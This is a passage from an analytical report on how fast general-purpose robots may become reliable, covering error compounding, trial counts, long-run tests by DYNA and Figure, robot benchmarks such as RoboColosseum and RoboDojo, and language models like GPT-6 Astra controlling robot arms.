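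Testing ten chores in each of 20 homes would be enough to distinguish a large success from a large failure. If the robot finished 60% to 80% of the new chores, Physical Intelligence's own figures would have held up outside the company, and Hurst's claim that more data won't solve the problem would be hard to defend. If it finished most of the familiar chores but only one new chore in ten, its skills would carry over to new homes but mostly not to new chores. Such robots might still sell well as cleaners, but a general-purpose robot by 2030 would look unlikely. The organisers would need new chores for every trial, since companies would soon be training on the old ones.

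## Whether robots can become reliable fast enough

A robot that finished seven out of ten new chores in a trial in strangers' homes would be doing very well, but an owner would still have to check every chore and redo three of the ten. The fast schedule requires robots to learn many tasks by about 2030 and to fail at them less often than this.

### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over a long chore, as in the dishwasher example with 61 actions. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish even a 20-step chore only 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), if steps fail independently and the robot can't retry them.

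Real robots do sometimes get a second try, and this changes the figures a lot:

| Success rate per step | Chore finished, no retries | Chore finished, one retry after any failed step | Chore finished, one retry, but half of failures can't be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 32% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 90% |

If every mistake can be undone, allowing one retry per step cuts the failure rate of a robot that succeeds at 90% of steps from 10% to 1% per step. A robot can pick up a dropped shirt and try again, but it can't undo a broken glass. If half of its failures can't be undone, the robot has a 32% chance of finishing a 20-step task with one retry per step, and unlimited retries raise that to only 34%.

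These figures also assume that the robot notices its mistake and that the second try is as likely to work as the first. A robot that misjudges the edge of a clear glass will probably misjudge it again. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), AI models for robots tended to level off at around 80% success in single attempts at complex dexterous tasks, and in long runs they often got into states they couldn't recover from. The article covered the launch of a model meant to fix this, so it may exaggerate the older models' failures.

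Companies can train robots to recover from mistakes. Physical Intelligence says that letting its π0.6 model learn from its own practice can cut failure rates by half or more. Robots running the resulting model made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., and assembled and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a real factory.

### How many trials a claim needs

The 20 dishes in Manifold's cooking question were too few to show 99% reliability. To show that with the usual 95% confidence, a robot needs about 300 trials without a failure. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would get through 300 trials without failing only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and a less reliable robot would do so even less often. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, the required totals rise to about 470 and 4,700 trials.

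Most tests are far smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports that tests of VLAs on real robots still use 25 or fewer runs per condition, almost always without confidence intervals. Even 25 successes in 25 runs only support a claim that the robot succeeds at least about 89% of the time. Such tests are also poor at detecting progress. If one robot fails 10% of the time and its successor 5%, the successor will score no better in about a third of 25-run comparisons.

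Larger tests take a long time. A household that ran its dishwasher once a day would need over eight years to give a robot 3,000 trials, though 20 households could do it in five months. The trials also have to resemble the work the robot will do. Three thousand perfect loads of the same plates in the same kitchen would be weak evidence that the robot is reliable with other dishes or in other kitchens.

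### A day of napkins and three months of towels

DYNA Robotics, a Californian startup, ran one of the first long tests of a robot controlled by a general AI model. For 24 hours, a pair of arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the robot folded more than 850 napkins at 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate. *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) gives the number as more than 700. It describes the run as an internal test and reports the company's claim that nobody had to step in.

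A 99.4% success rate over 850 napkins means about five failures. If the failures were independent, that supports a claim of at least 98.8% reliability, and using the lower count hardly changes this. So the test was large enough to support DYNA's claim, which is unusual in robotics. But it covered only one pair of arms and one kind of object, and DYNA did the scoring.

The company's commercial work is better evidence, because customers can send back a bad towel. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months at a business called Monster Laundry, and that 99% passed the quality check. heise online reports that DYNA's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses. A 1% rejection rate means about 2,000 bad towels, which a laundry can refold. The rate doesn't measure how often staff had to help the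 robot.

DYNA later demonstrated a model that folds shirts of different fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour. Gobano claims a 99.5% success rate for its towel robot, further evidence that robots can become reliable at folding simple items. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids for another narrow job, plugging flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed.

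### Figure's eight-day shift

Figure's robot worked for an hour at a quarter of human speed, with a claimed 95% accuracy, in the package-sorting run that Rivière and Denain graded. On 13 May 2026, Figure began livestreaming a much longer test. The robots had to find the barcode on a small package, pick the package up, and place it barcode-down on a conveyor, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said people take about three seconds per package and that the robots now roughly matched them. Figure had planned an eight-hour test but kept it going. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three robots handled 249,560 packages in 200 hours with no hardware failure.

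That comes to one package every 2.9 seconds for the whole team. If this is also the speed of a single robot, as Adcock's comparison suggests, only one was sorting at a time. techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours* also describes the robots as taking turns. So no single robot worked for 200 hours, and if the three shared the work equally, each did about 67.

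Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports that a stuck Figure robot could trigger an automatic reset, and that one with a software or hardware problem could leave for maintenance while another took over. These features are sensible for a warehouse, but they mean that an uninterrupted run of the line doesn't show that each robot worked without trouble.

The setting was also easy because the test took place in Figure's own building and the conveyor kept returning the same packages to the robots. The robots sometimes misjudged a grip or dropped a plastic bag, according to techAU. The total of 249,560 counts every package handled, whether or not the robots handled it correctly. If accuracy had stayed at 95%, about 12,500 of them would have been errors. The Rundown Robotics reports that experts found the run technically impressive but "more like a science project", because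 of its accuracy problems and narrow task.

Some viewers suspected people were secretly controlling the robots, which Adcock denied. A livestream is much harder to edit than a promotional video, but the public could not inspect the controls, and nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the run.

Even at face value, the result is fairly weak evidence of how long the machines will last. By the same reasoning as for the trial counts, 200 hours without a hardware failure supports an average of at least 67 hours between failures, which is less than two working weeks. Parts that wear out slowly need a longer test. Hindustan Times reports that Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend per package, Figure's line would have to run non-stop for nearly two years to bend a wire that many times.

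### Mean time between failures

Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, the average time a robot works before it fails or needs help. But a robot can fail without needing help. DYNA's robot spoiled a napkin about once every five hours, but it went 24 hours without needing help because it could leave a badly folded napkin and start the next one. If it had got stuck on each bad napkin, someone would have had to help it every time.

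In *Habilis-β* (2026), Tommoro Robotics measured how long robots worked between interventions. It ran each model for an hour on the same repeated task and counted an intervention whenever the robot exceeded a time limit or an operator had to stop it. On a humanoid doing logistics work, Tommoro's model averaged 137 seconds between interventions, or about 26 interventions an hour, while π0.5 averaged 46 seconds, or about 78 an hour.

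Tommoro ran the comparison itself, so the results may overstate its own model's advantage. The more useful finding is that models with a high success rate in single trials could get worse quickly when they had to repeat a task. Someone normally puts everything back in place before each trial, but in continuous work a box left slightly crooked becomes the starting point for the next attempt, and small errors accumulate. Tommoro addressed this by training on about 10 hours of recordings in which people repeated the task many times without resetting the scene.

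Time between failures can also be misleading. A robot that works at half speed will go twice as long between failures even if it makes just as many mistakes per job. In Tommoro's simulated tests, its model ran only slightly longer than π0.5 before needing an intervention (39 seconds against 31), but it finished about six tasks between interventions, compared with about one for π0.5.

Outside checks on such figures have only recently begun. In March 2026, Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL, the benchmark that Arkhangelskiy's paper describes. It measures units per hour and mean time between failures on physical robots (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL* describes hundreds of runs for each of four VLAs, all using the same arm to move items from one bin to another. The human operator didn't know which model was running, which reduces the scope for favouritism.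 The best model worked at 5% of human throughput, according to Positronic Robotics' *How Do You Know If a Robot Is Getting Better?*. *PhAIL*, an AI-generated news item credited to Smith, says that this model needed help every four minutes, a figure worth confirming before anyone relies on it.

Moving items between bins is very close to the warehouse picking that robots already do commercially with over 99% reliability (possibly 99.9%, according to roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed). But those robots use systems built for the job, and the general models that the fast schedule depends on don't yet do it reliably.

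### How reliable is reliable enough?

Whether robots can become reliable fast enough depends on the job. If a home robot does three chores a day, a 90% success rate means about two failed chores a week, 99% means about one a month, and 99.9% means about one a year. Many people would probably accept two badly folded piles of laundry a week, but not two broken plates. Rivière and Denain think there would be a large market for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, even at about $20,000.

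Businesses often tolerate fewer failures. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the robotics executive Melonee Wise says that AI is currently "not robust enough to meet the requirements of the market." A robot can be useful sooner if it can call a remote worker for help, as Waymo's taxis do, but it would not be working unaided.

Rintamaki's target for the end of 2026 was 90% reliability. If that were enough, the fast schedule would need only modest further progress. But if most ordinary manual work needs 99.9%, failures have to become 100 times rarer than at 90%, and how quickly robots improve matters a great deal.

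### What cars and software suggest

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared how fast they are improving in several fields. Its main measure is the time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human professional an hour.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the time-horizon measure from software to mathematics, science questions, computer use and driving. Time horizons were doubling every two to six months in software and reasoning, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's driving system.

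The driving figure is based on the average distance cars travelled before the driver took over, as recorded by surveys and two tracking apps. METR weighted city and motorway miles equally and converted distance into time, using speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on motorways. The result therefore measures time between failures, whereas most of the other figures come from scores on sets of test questions.

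METR points out that Tesla owners may use the system mostly in conditions they know it can handle. It also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed to include it. The 20-month figure therefore describes one company's product, and automated driving as a whole may have improved at a different rate.

### The same arithmetic for robots

Suppose a robot completes 90% of its chores at the end of 2026. To reach 99.9%, its failure rate has to fall from one in ten chores to one in a thousand, so the average number of chores between failures has to double 6.6 times (2^6.6 ≈ 100).

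| Target | Doublings from 90% | One doubling every four months | One doubling every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.3 | 1.1 years (early 2028) | 5.5 years (mid-2032) |
| 99.9% | 6.6 | 2.2 years (early 2029) | 11 years (early 2038) |

If robots improve as fast as software has, they would reach both 99% and 99.9% reliability in time for the fast schedule. If they improve at the rate of Tesla's cars, they would reach 99% between the fast and slow schedules, and 99.9% late enough to fit the slow one. People who agree on the rate of improvement could therefore still disagree about the date, because they have different levels of reliability in mind.

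To go from 90% to 99.9% reliability by the end of 2030, robots would have to halve their failure rate about every seven months. If each halving took 17 months or more, they wouldn't reach 99.9% before 2036. Most of the rates METR found for software and reasoning are fast enough to meet the 2030 date, but Tesla's is too slow even for 2036.

Starting at 90% is generous, because Physical Intelligence reports 60% to 80% on new tasks. A robot starting at 70% would need 8.2 doublings to reach 99.9%, which would take 2.7 years at the faster rate and almost 14 years at the slower one.

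The software rate also doesn't translate exactly into reliability, because a model whose time horizon doubles can do longer tasks but doesn't necessarily fail half as often on a given task. On the curve that METR fits to its software tasks, each doubling multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8. Going from 90% to 99.9% would then take nearly eight doublings, or 2.6 years if the horizon doubles every four months. This makes the software comparison slightly less favourable to the fast schedule, but it doesn't change the overall conclusion.

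### Are robots more like software or cars?

No one has shown that either rate holds for manipulation. METR's data appendix mentions RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, but METR reports no trend for it. No published series appears to track the failure rate of robot manipulation over several years with the task and scoring held constant. One reason is that such tests take more labor than language tests, because someone has to put the objects back after many of the runs.

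Robots may improve faster than Tesla's cars did. A car often has to get a manoeuvre right the first time, but a robot folding laundry can stop, look again and retry. Companies can also let robots practise and fail without endangering anyone. Physical Intelligence halved failure rates on some tasks with a single change in training, which amounts to one doubling of reliability. If Gao is right that a few dozen robots practising together can reach 99.9% success on a task, the last few doublings can come quickly.

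But those gains came from practising particular tasks. A general-purpose robot has to be reliable at thousands of tasks, including ones it has never practised. And as robots improve, the remaining failures become rarer and more varied. Engineers get about 100 failures to study from 1,000 runs of a robot that fails one time in ten, but only about one if it fails one time in a thousand. A larger fleet can make up for this, which is one argument for Tesla's plan to have thousands of robots practise at once.

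Handling objects also requires more precision than driving. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. This helps explain why manipulation is less reliable today, but we can't tell from it how fast manipulation will improve.

The long runs also don't show how quickly robots are becoming more reliable. DYNA reported a 99.4% success rate folding napkins in 2025, and Gobano reported 99.5% folding towels in 2026. Because the tasks differed, these results can't show whether progress stalled. Figure's published runs grew from one hour to 200 hours, but that measures how long the company kept the test going, not how often the robots failed.

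Repeating one of the existing tests would be much more informative. In February 2026, Tommoro's model lasted 137 seconds between interventions. If the best models' time between interventions doubles every four months, the same one-hour test a year later should show about 18 minutes between interventions, or about three interventions an hour. If it doubles every 20 months, the test should show about three and a half minutes, or about 17 interventions an hour. A few one-hour runs could distinguish these results, provided the developers hadn't just collected more recordings of that task.

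## Why current evaluations leave the dispute open

Repeating Tommoro's test a year later would show how fast robots are improving, but researchers seldom repeat robot tests. More often, a team builds a new test with its own tasks, robots and scoring rules, so nobody can tell whether a higher score than an earlier team's means better robots or an easier test.

Most teams test policies in simulation, on a standard physical setup, or by comparing pairs of policies in many places. These methods are fairly good at showing which of today's policies is better, but they have not yet produced a record of how close robots are getting to doing most manual work.

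### Tests in simulation

Simulated tests are cheap, but a policy trained and tested in the same simulated environments can learn the simulator's quirks instead of the task. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing only policies trained on recordings of a real robot arm. All 120 tasks involve moving objects around on a table, but some also require the robot to count, compare sizes or understand spatial relations. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28% of its attempts, but in only 15.3% when the researchers worded the same instructions more vaguely.

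Yang and colleagues compared these results with RoboArena, a ranking based on tests with real robots. Four policies had scores on both, and the two tests put them in the same order. There are 24 ways to order four policies, so a perfect match would happen by luck about 4% of the time. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four policies belong to Physical Intelligence's π series, and almost any reasonable test would probably put the newest of those first.

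X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct check. The company rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation and ran one policy, trained only on real data, on both the real and simulated versions. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.84 for scores that gave credit for partial progress.

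Simulated and real success rates matched very closely on five easier tasks, with a correlation of 0.96, but poorly on three that required precision. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of its real attempts and none of its simulated ones. In simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold up after a bad placement, and the policy could not handle folded glasses. Even on an easy task, the robots could behave differently while having similar success rates. The real robot picked up a spoon on the first try, but the simulated one typically needed about ten tries.

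X Square Robot's correlations come from eight tasks with a single policy, so they show that the simulator roughly predicts which tasks will be hard for that policy. To measure progress, we would also need evidence that a policy that gains ten points in simulation gets better in reality, which would require comparing different policies.

Simulated tests also leave out much of the work that is hardest for robots. RoboLab has no cloth, cables or bags, and few tasks that need careful control of force. Brooks thinks robots will take longest to get good at this kind of handling, so a good score on RoboLab would be little evidence against his view.

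### A standard table

In physical tests, small differences in lighting or camera position can change the result, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues found when they reorganised their laboratory. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove these differences. They fix the positions of the robot arms, cameras and lights. Before each trial, the operator moves the objects until they line up with a transparent picture of the correct layout, shown over the live camera image. Three people then separately score a recording of the trial in a double-blind procedure.

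RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The simulated tasks test whether a policy can cope with new surroundings, remember what it saw, finish long sequences, move precisely and follow unfamiliar instructions. In one memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot must later pick out a matching one. Three models of two-armed robot each perform six of the real tasks, and each policy gets ten trials per task.

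This design makes comparisons between policies much fairer, but it doesn't show how the policies would perform on a different table. Chen and colleagues also supply 100 demonstrations of every real task, so the physical half of RoboDojo mostly measures how well policies learn known tasks. Because they chose not to match the simulated tasks to the real ones, RoboDojo can't show directly whether simulated scores predict real ones.

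To get a verified place on the leaderboard, a team must publish its model and code. Teams that don't publish can run the test privately, but their results appear separately as unverified. The rule discourages cheating, but companies that keep their best models secret have a reason to stay off the verified list. Those models may matter most for judging whether general-purpose robots will arrive soon.

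### Comparing policies in pairs

If every test happens in a different kitchen, success rates can mislead because one policy may get easier kitchens than another. Comparing policies in pairs avoids this problem. An evaluator sets a task, runs policy A, puts everything back, runs policy B, and records which did better without knowing which policy was which. After many comparisons, a statistical model is used to calculate a rating for each policy.

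In the Bradley–Terry model, a common choice, each policy has a strength, and its chance of beating an opponent is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If A has a strength of 6, B of 2 and C of 1, A should beat B three times out of four and C six times out of seven. We can therefore rank A above C even if they have never been compared directly.

The predictions depend only on the ratios between the three strengths, so multiplying all three by ten would leave every prediction the same. This means we can't tell from the ratings whether A finishes nine chores out of ten or just does less badly than its rivals. Chess ratings have the same limitation, since the top-rated player in a club may still play badly.

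RoboArena applied this method to general robot policies in 2025. Evaluators at seven academic institutions made 612 comparisons on one type of robot arm, choosing their own tasks and objects. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting rankings were closer to those from exhaustive testing than were rankings from a conventional single-site test. This is good evidence that the method works for ranking policies.

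### RoboColosseum

RoboColosseum is a much larger version of the same idea. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs and three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). Across the study, they used four robot bodies: a cheap single arm called the SO-101, a Franka research arm, a pair of YAM arms, and Unitree's G1 humanoid.

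The main ranking accounts for task difficulty. Its model bases a policy's chance of success on the policy's ability minus the task's difficulty. The task's estimated difficulty rises if both policies fail and falls if both succeed. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success on the same task. That lead could separate a policy that succeeds 1% of the time from one that succeeds 9% of the time, or a 90% policy from a 99% one. The first pair would be useless in a home and the second might be worth buying, but the rating gap would be the same.

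Nguyen and colleagues also published absolute success rates for six categories of tasks, such as opening things or handling cloth. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. MolmoAct2, the best of the VLAs in every category, would be expected to win 58% to 77% of comparisons with an average opponent, counting a tie as half a win, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks. It could win so often because these category rankings counted whichever policy got further as the winner, even if neither finished.

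The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10. This gap may be exaggerated because evaluators recorded the difficulty along with the results, and someone who has just watched two robots fail may well rate the task as harder.

In 901 direct comparisons between general AI models and VLAs, the general models got further in 394, the VLAs got further in 265, and the rest were ties. But Grok 4.7 did worse than the VLAs it was compared with. All such results also depend partly on the harness.

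### Different winners on different robots

The second part of RoboColosseum tested only the five VLAs, after fine-tuning, which is further training on demonstrations of a particular task. It used 20 tasks, five for each robot body. For each task, every policy got the same 100 demonstrations, recorded where the test would happen, and then had 25 trials. The table gives the average share of each task's steps that a policy completed, with its rank on that body in brackets.

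| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 85.4% (2) | 91.2% (1) | 97.2% (1) | 16.3% (4) | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 89.0% (1) | 56.4% (4) | 52.6% (4) | 22.7% (2) | 11 |
| MolmoAct2 | 71.8% (3) | 78.2% (2) | 72.1% (3) | 19.8% (3) | 11 |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 55.2% (5) | 59.4% (3) | 48.3% (5) | 23.2% (1) | 14 |
| G0.5 | 58.8% (4) | 44.8% (5) | 89.1% (2) | 13.3% (5) | 16 |

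Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all four bodies had ranked the policies identically, the sums in the last column would be 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. If the rankings had cancelled out completely, every sum would be 12. To get W, we square each sum's distance from 12, add up the squares, and divide by 160, the total for perfect agreement. The squares here add up to 38, so W is 0.24.

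The rankings agree no more than expected by chance, although Nguyen and colleagues call this weak agreement. Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, on which every policy did badly. For the other three bodies, W is 0.51, compared with 0.33 expected by chance. A policy that does well on one arm may therefore be somewhat more likely to do well on another, though five policies are too few to be sure. Each body also had its own tasks, so the order may have changed because of the tasks rather than the bodies.

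Fine-tuning also changed the order. π0.5 ranked last among the VLAs on the Franka arm before fine-tuning and first after it. Across the three non-humanoid bodies, 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept the same order, while about 15 would have done so by chance. The two parts of the study used different tasks, scoring and starting versions of the models, so we can't conclude that policies that learn quickly are bad at unfamiliar work. But a policy's place in one ranking isn't a reliable measure of its general ability.

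People who expect general-purpose robots soon could cite this study's finding that π0.5 completed 93.6% of its trials on the YAM arms after fine-tuning. Those who think such robots are years away could cite the results without fine-tuning, where no system completed more than 13% of its trials in any category. The results without fine-tuning are more relevant to general-purpose robots, because an owner won't record 100 demonstrations of every chore. But they cover only the systems tested, which included Physical Intelligence's π0.5 but not its newer π0.7, or any model from Figure or Tesla.

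### No finished task on the humanoid

The G1 humanoid had to put a plate in a rack, carry a box to a table, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up keys. In 625 trials, no policy finished any of these tasks. Average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

Those averages are what we might expect from robots that could approach the work but do very little of it. The first of the five steps in the plate task is "Walk forward", so a robot that walked up to the counter and did nothing else would score 20%. A robot that completed only the first step of every task, which is either walking or squatting, would average about 18%. Some policies did more than this on particular tasks. π0.5, for example, averaged 44% on loading the washing machine.

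This is fairly strong evidence that a general policy and 100 demonstrations aren't enough to make today's G1 useful around the house. It is weaker evidence about humanoids from companies that train their own models for their own robots, and weaker still about robots on wheels.

### More trials and steadier rankings

One reply to doubts about these rankings is that they become steadier with more trials. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split their sites into two random halves and ranked the systems in each. On the Franka and YAM arms, the two halves agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems. On the SO-101, they agreed on only 59%, not much better than chance.

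They also ranked the systems using random samples of the comparisons. On average, about 1,120 comparisons were enough to put 90% of pairs in the same order as the full data did, and 4,755 were enough for 95%. The 95% agreement is unsurprising, because a sample of 4,755 contains 83% of the full data. Choosing the most informative comparisons, instead of picking them at random, cut the number needed for 90% agreement from about 1,000 to between 400 and 500.

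Larger tests produce more dependable rankings, but they don't show whether the leading policy is good enough. A low success rate measured in one autumn, however precisely, also doesn't show how fast policies are improving.

### Few trials, in few settings

Most robot studies are far smaller than RoboColosseum. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task and vary only a few conditions. With RoboLab's ten trials per task, the measured success rate on one task has a margin of error of about plus or minus 30 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time, though averages over many tasks are more precise.

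To see what thorough testing would involve, Liao and colleagues varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table's height (three levels), and the camera's position (three places). That makes 1,089 combinations for a single task, though not all were usable. They ran 2,331 trials on real robots across three tasks.

They then looked for a way to use fewer trials. After each trial, their software predicts how the policy would score in every untested setup and how uncertain each prediction is, then chooses the setup where a trial would be most informative. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing setups at random.

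That saving would help a laboratory, but kitchens differ in many more than three ways. Adding five kinds of lighting would raise the number of combinations to 5,445, an increase that would far outweigh a 40% saving. Performance can also fall sharply in unfamiliar settings, so results from familiar ones alone can make the problem look nearly solved. In X Square Robot's simulated tests, the company's own policy opened a door in 90% of attempts in familiar settings and 2.5% in unfamiliar ones.

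### Partial credit

Many tests now give partial credit for unfinished tasks. When every policy has a success rate of zero, as on the G1, only partial credit can tell them apart or show early improvement. It also helps engineers find the step that went wrong.

But partial credit can also make a policy look more capable than it is, as it did in the Humanoid Olympics. In RoboColosseum's laptop task, MolmoAct2 at least nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only seven. Its progress score was 80% and its success rate 28%. The gap was proportionally wider for DreamZero, one of the policies in X Square Robot's test, which scored 34 out of 100 for progress in familiar settings but finished fewer than 5% of its attempts.

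A progress score could therefore rise for several years while robots still left most jobs unfinished. But if most failures come at the last step, one improvement in fine control might turn many near misses into finished tasks, and the success rate would jump even though the progress score barely moved. Nobody can tell from the progress score alone which of these to expect.

### No human times

METR can measure an AI model's time horizon because it knows roughly how long its tasks take a human professional. Nguyen and colleagues give time limits but no human times. They allow a robot 20 seconds to close a laptop, which takes a person perhaps two. A robot that needed 19 seconds would get the same credit as one that needed two, so the success rate wouldn't show whether robots were approaching human speed.

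Reporting how long each task takes a person would also make tests easier to compare. Two teams might both report a 60% success rate, one on tasks that take a person five seconds and the other on tasks that take ten minutes. The second result would be far more impressive, but readers currently have to guess how long the tasks take from their descriptions. Timing a few people on each task would cost very little compared with testing the robots.

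### Who runs the tests

X Square Robot designed X2Real, ran most of the experiments on its own robots, and found that its own unreleased model came first, with a success rate of 53.9% in familiar settings. This can happen without cheating, because a company naturally builds a test around the tasks and hardware it knows, and its engineers know best how to train their own model.

Such tests don't always favour the company that runs them. Most of RoboLab's developers work at Nvidia, yet Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in only 7.2% of its attempts, about a quarter of the rate for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The result is more credible because it reflects poorly on Nvidia's own model.

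Academic tests aren't always fully independent either. Several of RoboColosseum's developers helped build MolmoAct2, the leading VLA in its open comparisons. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching, which rules out simple favouritism. But the YAM arms used MolmoAct2's hardware setup, and the VLAs tested on the SO-101 and YAM arms had trained on MolmoAct2's datasets, which might have given MolmoAct2 an advantage. RoboDojo goes furthest to prevent such problems by keeping companies out of its official evaluations, even as sponsors.

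### When a test becomes too easy

A fixed set of tasks can measure progress only until policies master it. Yang and colleagues complain that robot benchmarks quickly reach this point, partly because popular ones such as LIBERO use almost identical scenes for training and testing. Parts of RoboColosseum are already close to it. In the first published results, the fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 96% to 100% of trials on four of the five YAM tasks, which leaves little room to measure further progress on those four.

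The usual remedy is to keep changing the test. X Square Robot generates new combinations of objects, rooms and instructions, and Yang and colleagues use a language model to write new scenes and tasks. RoboDojo keeps some layouts hidden to check whether policies have learned only the public ones. These measures make it harder to train for the test, but the new tasks may differ in difficulty from the old ones. If the best policy scored 28% in 2026 and 40% on different tasks in 2027, we wouldn't know how much of the gain came from better policies.

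Testers could solve this by running an old policy alongside the new ones every year. If π0.5 still scored 28% on the 2027 tasks, those tasks would be about as hard for it as the earlier ones, and most of the newer policy's lead would probably be real progress. RoboColosseum suits this approach because its model already estimates task difficulty and policy ability together. But such a record takes years to build, and RoboColosseum's first results cover only 41 days.

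## Whether general language models can control robots

Nobody has a long record of how fast robots are improving, but METR has one for general AI models. If a model that gets better at reasoning also gets better at moving a robot arm, forecasters could use that record for robots too. Robots that improved as fast as software has would probably meet the fast schedule. If physical control instead needs its own data and its own models, progress in chatbots is much weaker evidence of when a robot will be able to load a dishwasher.

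Using language models to control robots could also spread new abilities faster. Engineers now usually fit each type of robot with its own model, which takes a lot of work. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, points out that a language model in a data centre could control any robot with an internet connection, so a robot already working in a factory might gain new skills from a software update. Isola acknowledges that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

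### From choosing skills to choosing positions

In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a request, such as cleaning up a spill, into steps chosen from skills the robot already had (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). For the next four years, language models mostly did the planning, while other software moved the robot's arm.

In early 2026, Epoch AI expected off-the-shelf language models to play a growing role in the "cognitive components" of robot tasks, such as deciding where objects belong. The models were still very bad at controlling the movements themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested language models on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, in which they chose every movement of a robot arm. The best model completed 5.5% of its attempts,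 and many models completed none.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. The following week, an OpenAI employee posted a video of Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with impressive results by the fifth attempt. Physical Intelligence had written in December 2025 that language models could solve olympiad maths problems but "can't write down the answer with a pencil". 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that by 20 September somebody had used Astra to draw Picasso's dove with a pencil held in a simulated five-fingered hand.

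Unlike the model in SayCan, Astra chooses the grippers' positions itself. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it receives images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's two arms and a text record of what has happened so far. It outputs a target for one or both grippers: where to move, how to turn, and whether to open or close. Conventional software works out the joint angles and moves the arms. Astra then receives new images and a measurement of how far each gripper ended up from its target, and chooses the next target. Engineers use the term "harness" for the software that connects a model to a robot and sets which commands the model can give and how often.

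Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, used a real two-armed robot to compare the old approach, in which Astra could only pick from a list of ready-made movements, with the new one, in which it controlled the arms directly. With the list, Astra put the only object on the table into the only container in 25% of trials. With direct control, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a harder version with three objects and two containers. A conventional control program that Astra had written in advance succeeded in only 30% of trials on the harder version, because it nearly always failed with oddly shaped objects such as clamps. Each test had only 20 scenes, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance.

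### Blocks, puzzle pieces and number tiles

Robocurve, which according to Y Combinator builds open-source tools for testing robots, connected Astra to a real pair of YAM arms. Astra put a red block in a bowl 19 times out of 20, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so 8 times. But Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts. 虎嗅网 reports that it often gripped the piece by its knob and carried it to the slot but couldn't insert it. With so few trials, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100% on the block and from 1% to 32% on the puzzle piece, but those ranges are far apart.

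Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger test. They gave Astra 50 attempts at each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, and its average success rate was higher than that of any of the 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard. The table compares Astra with the top two of those policies, DM0.5 and G0.5, in that order.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
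| Coping with new surroundings | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Moving precisely | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Finishing long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
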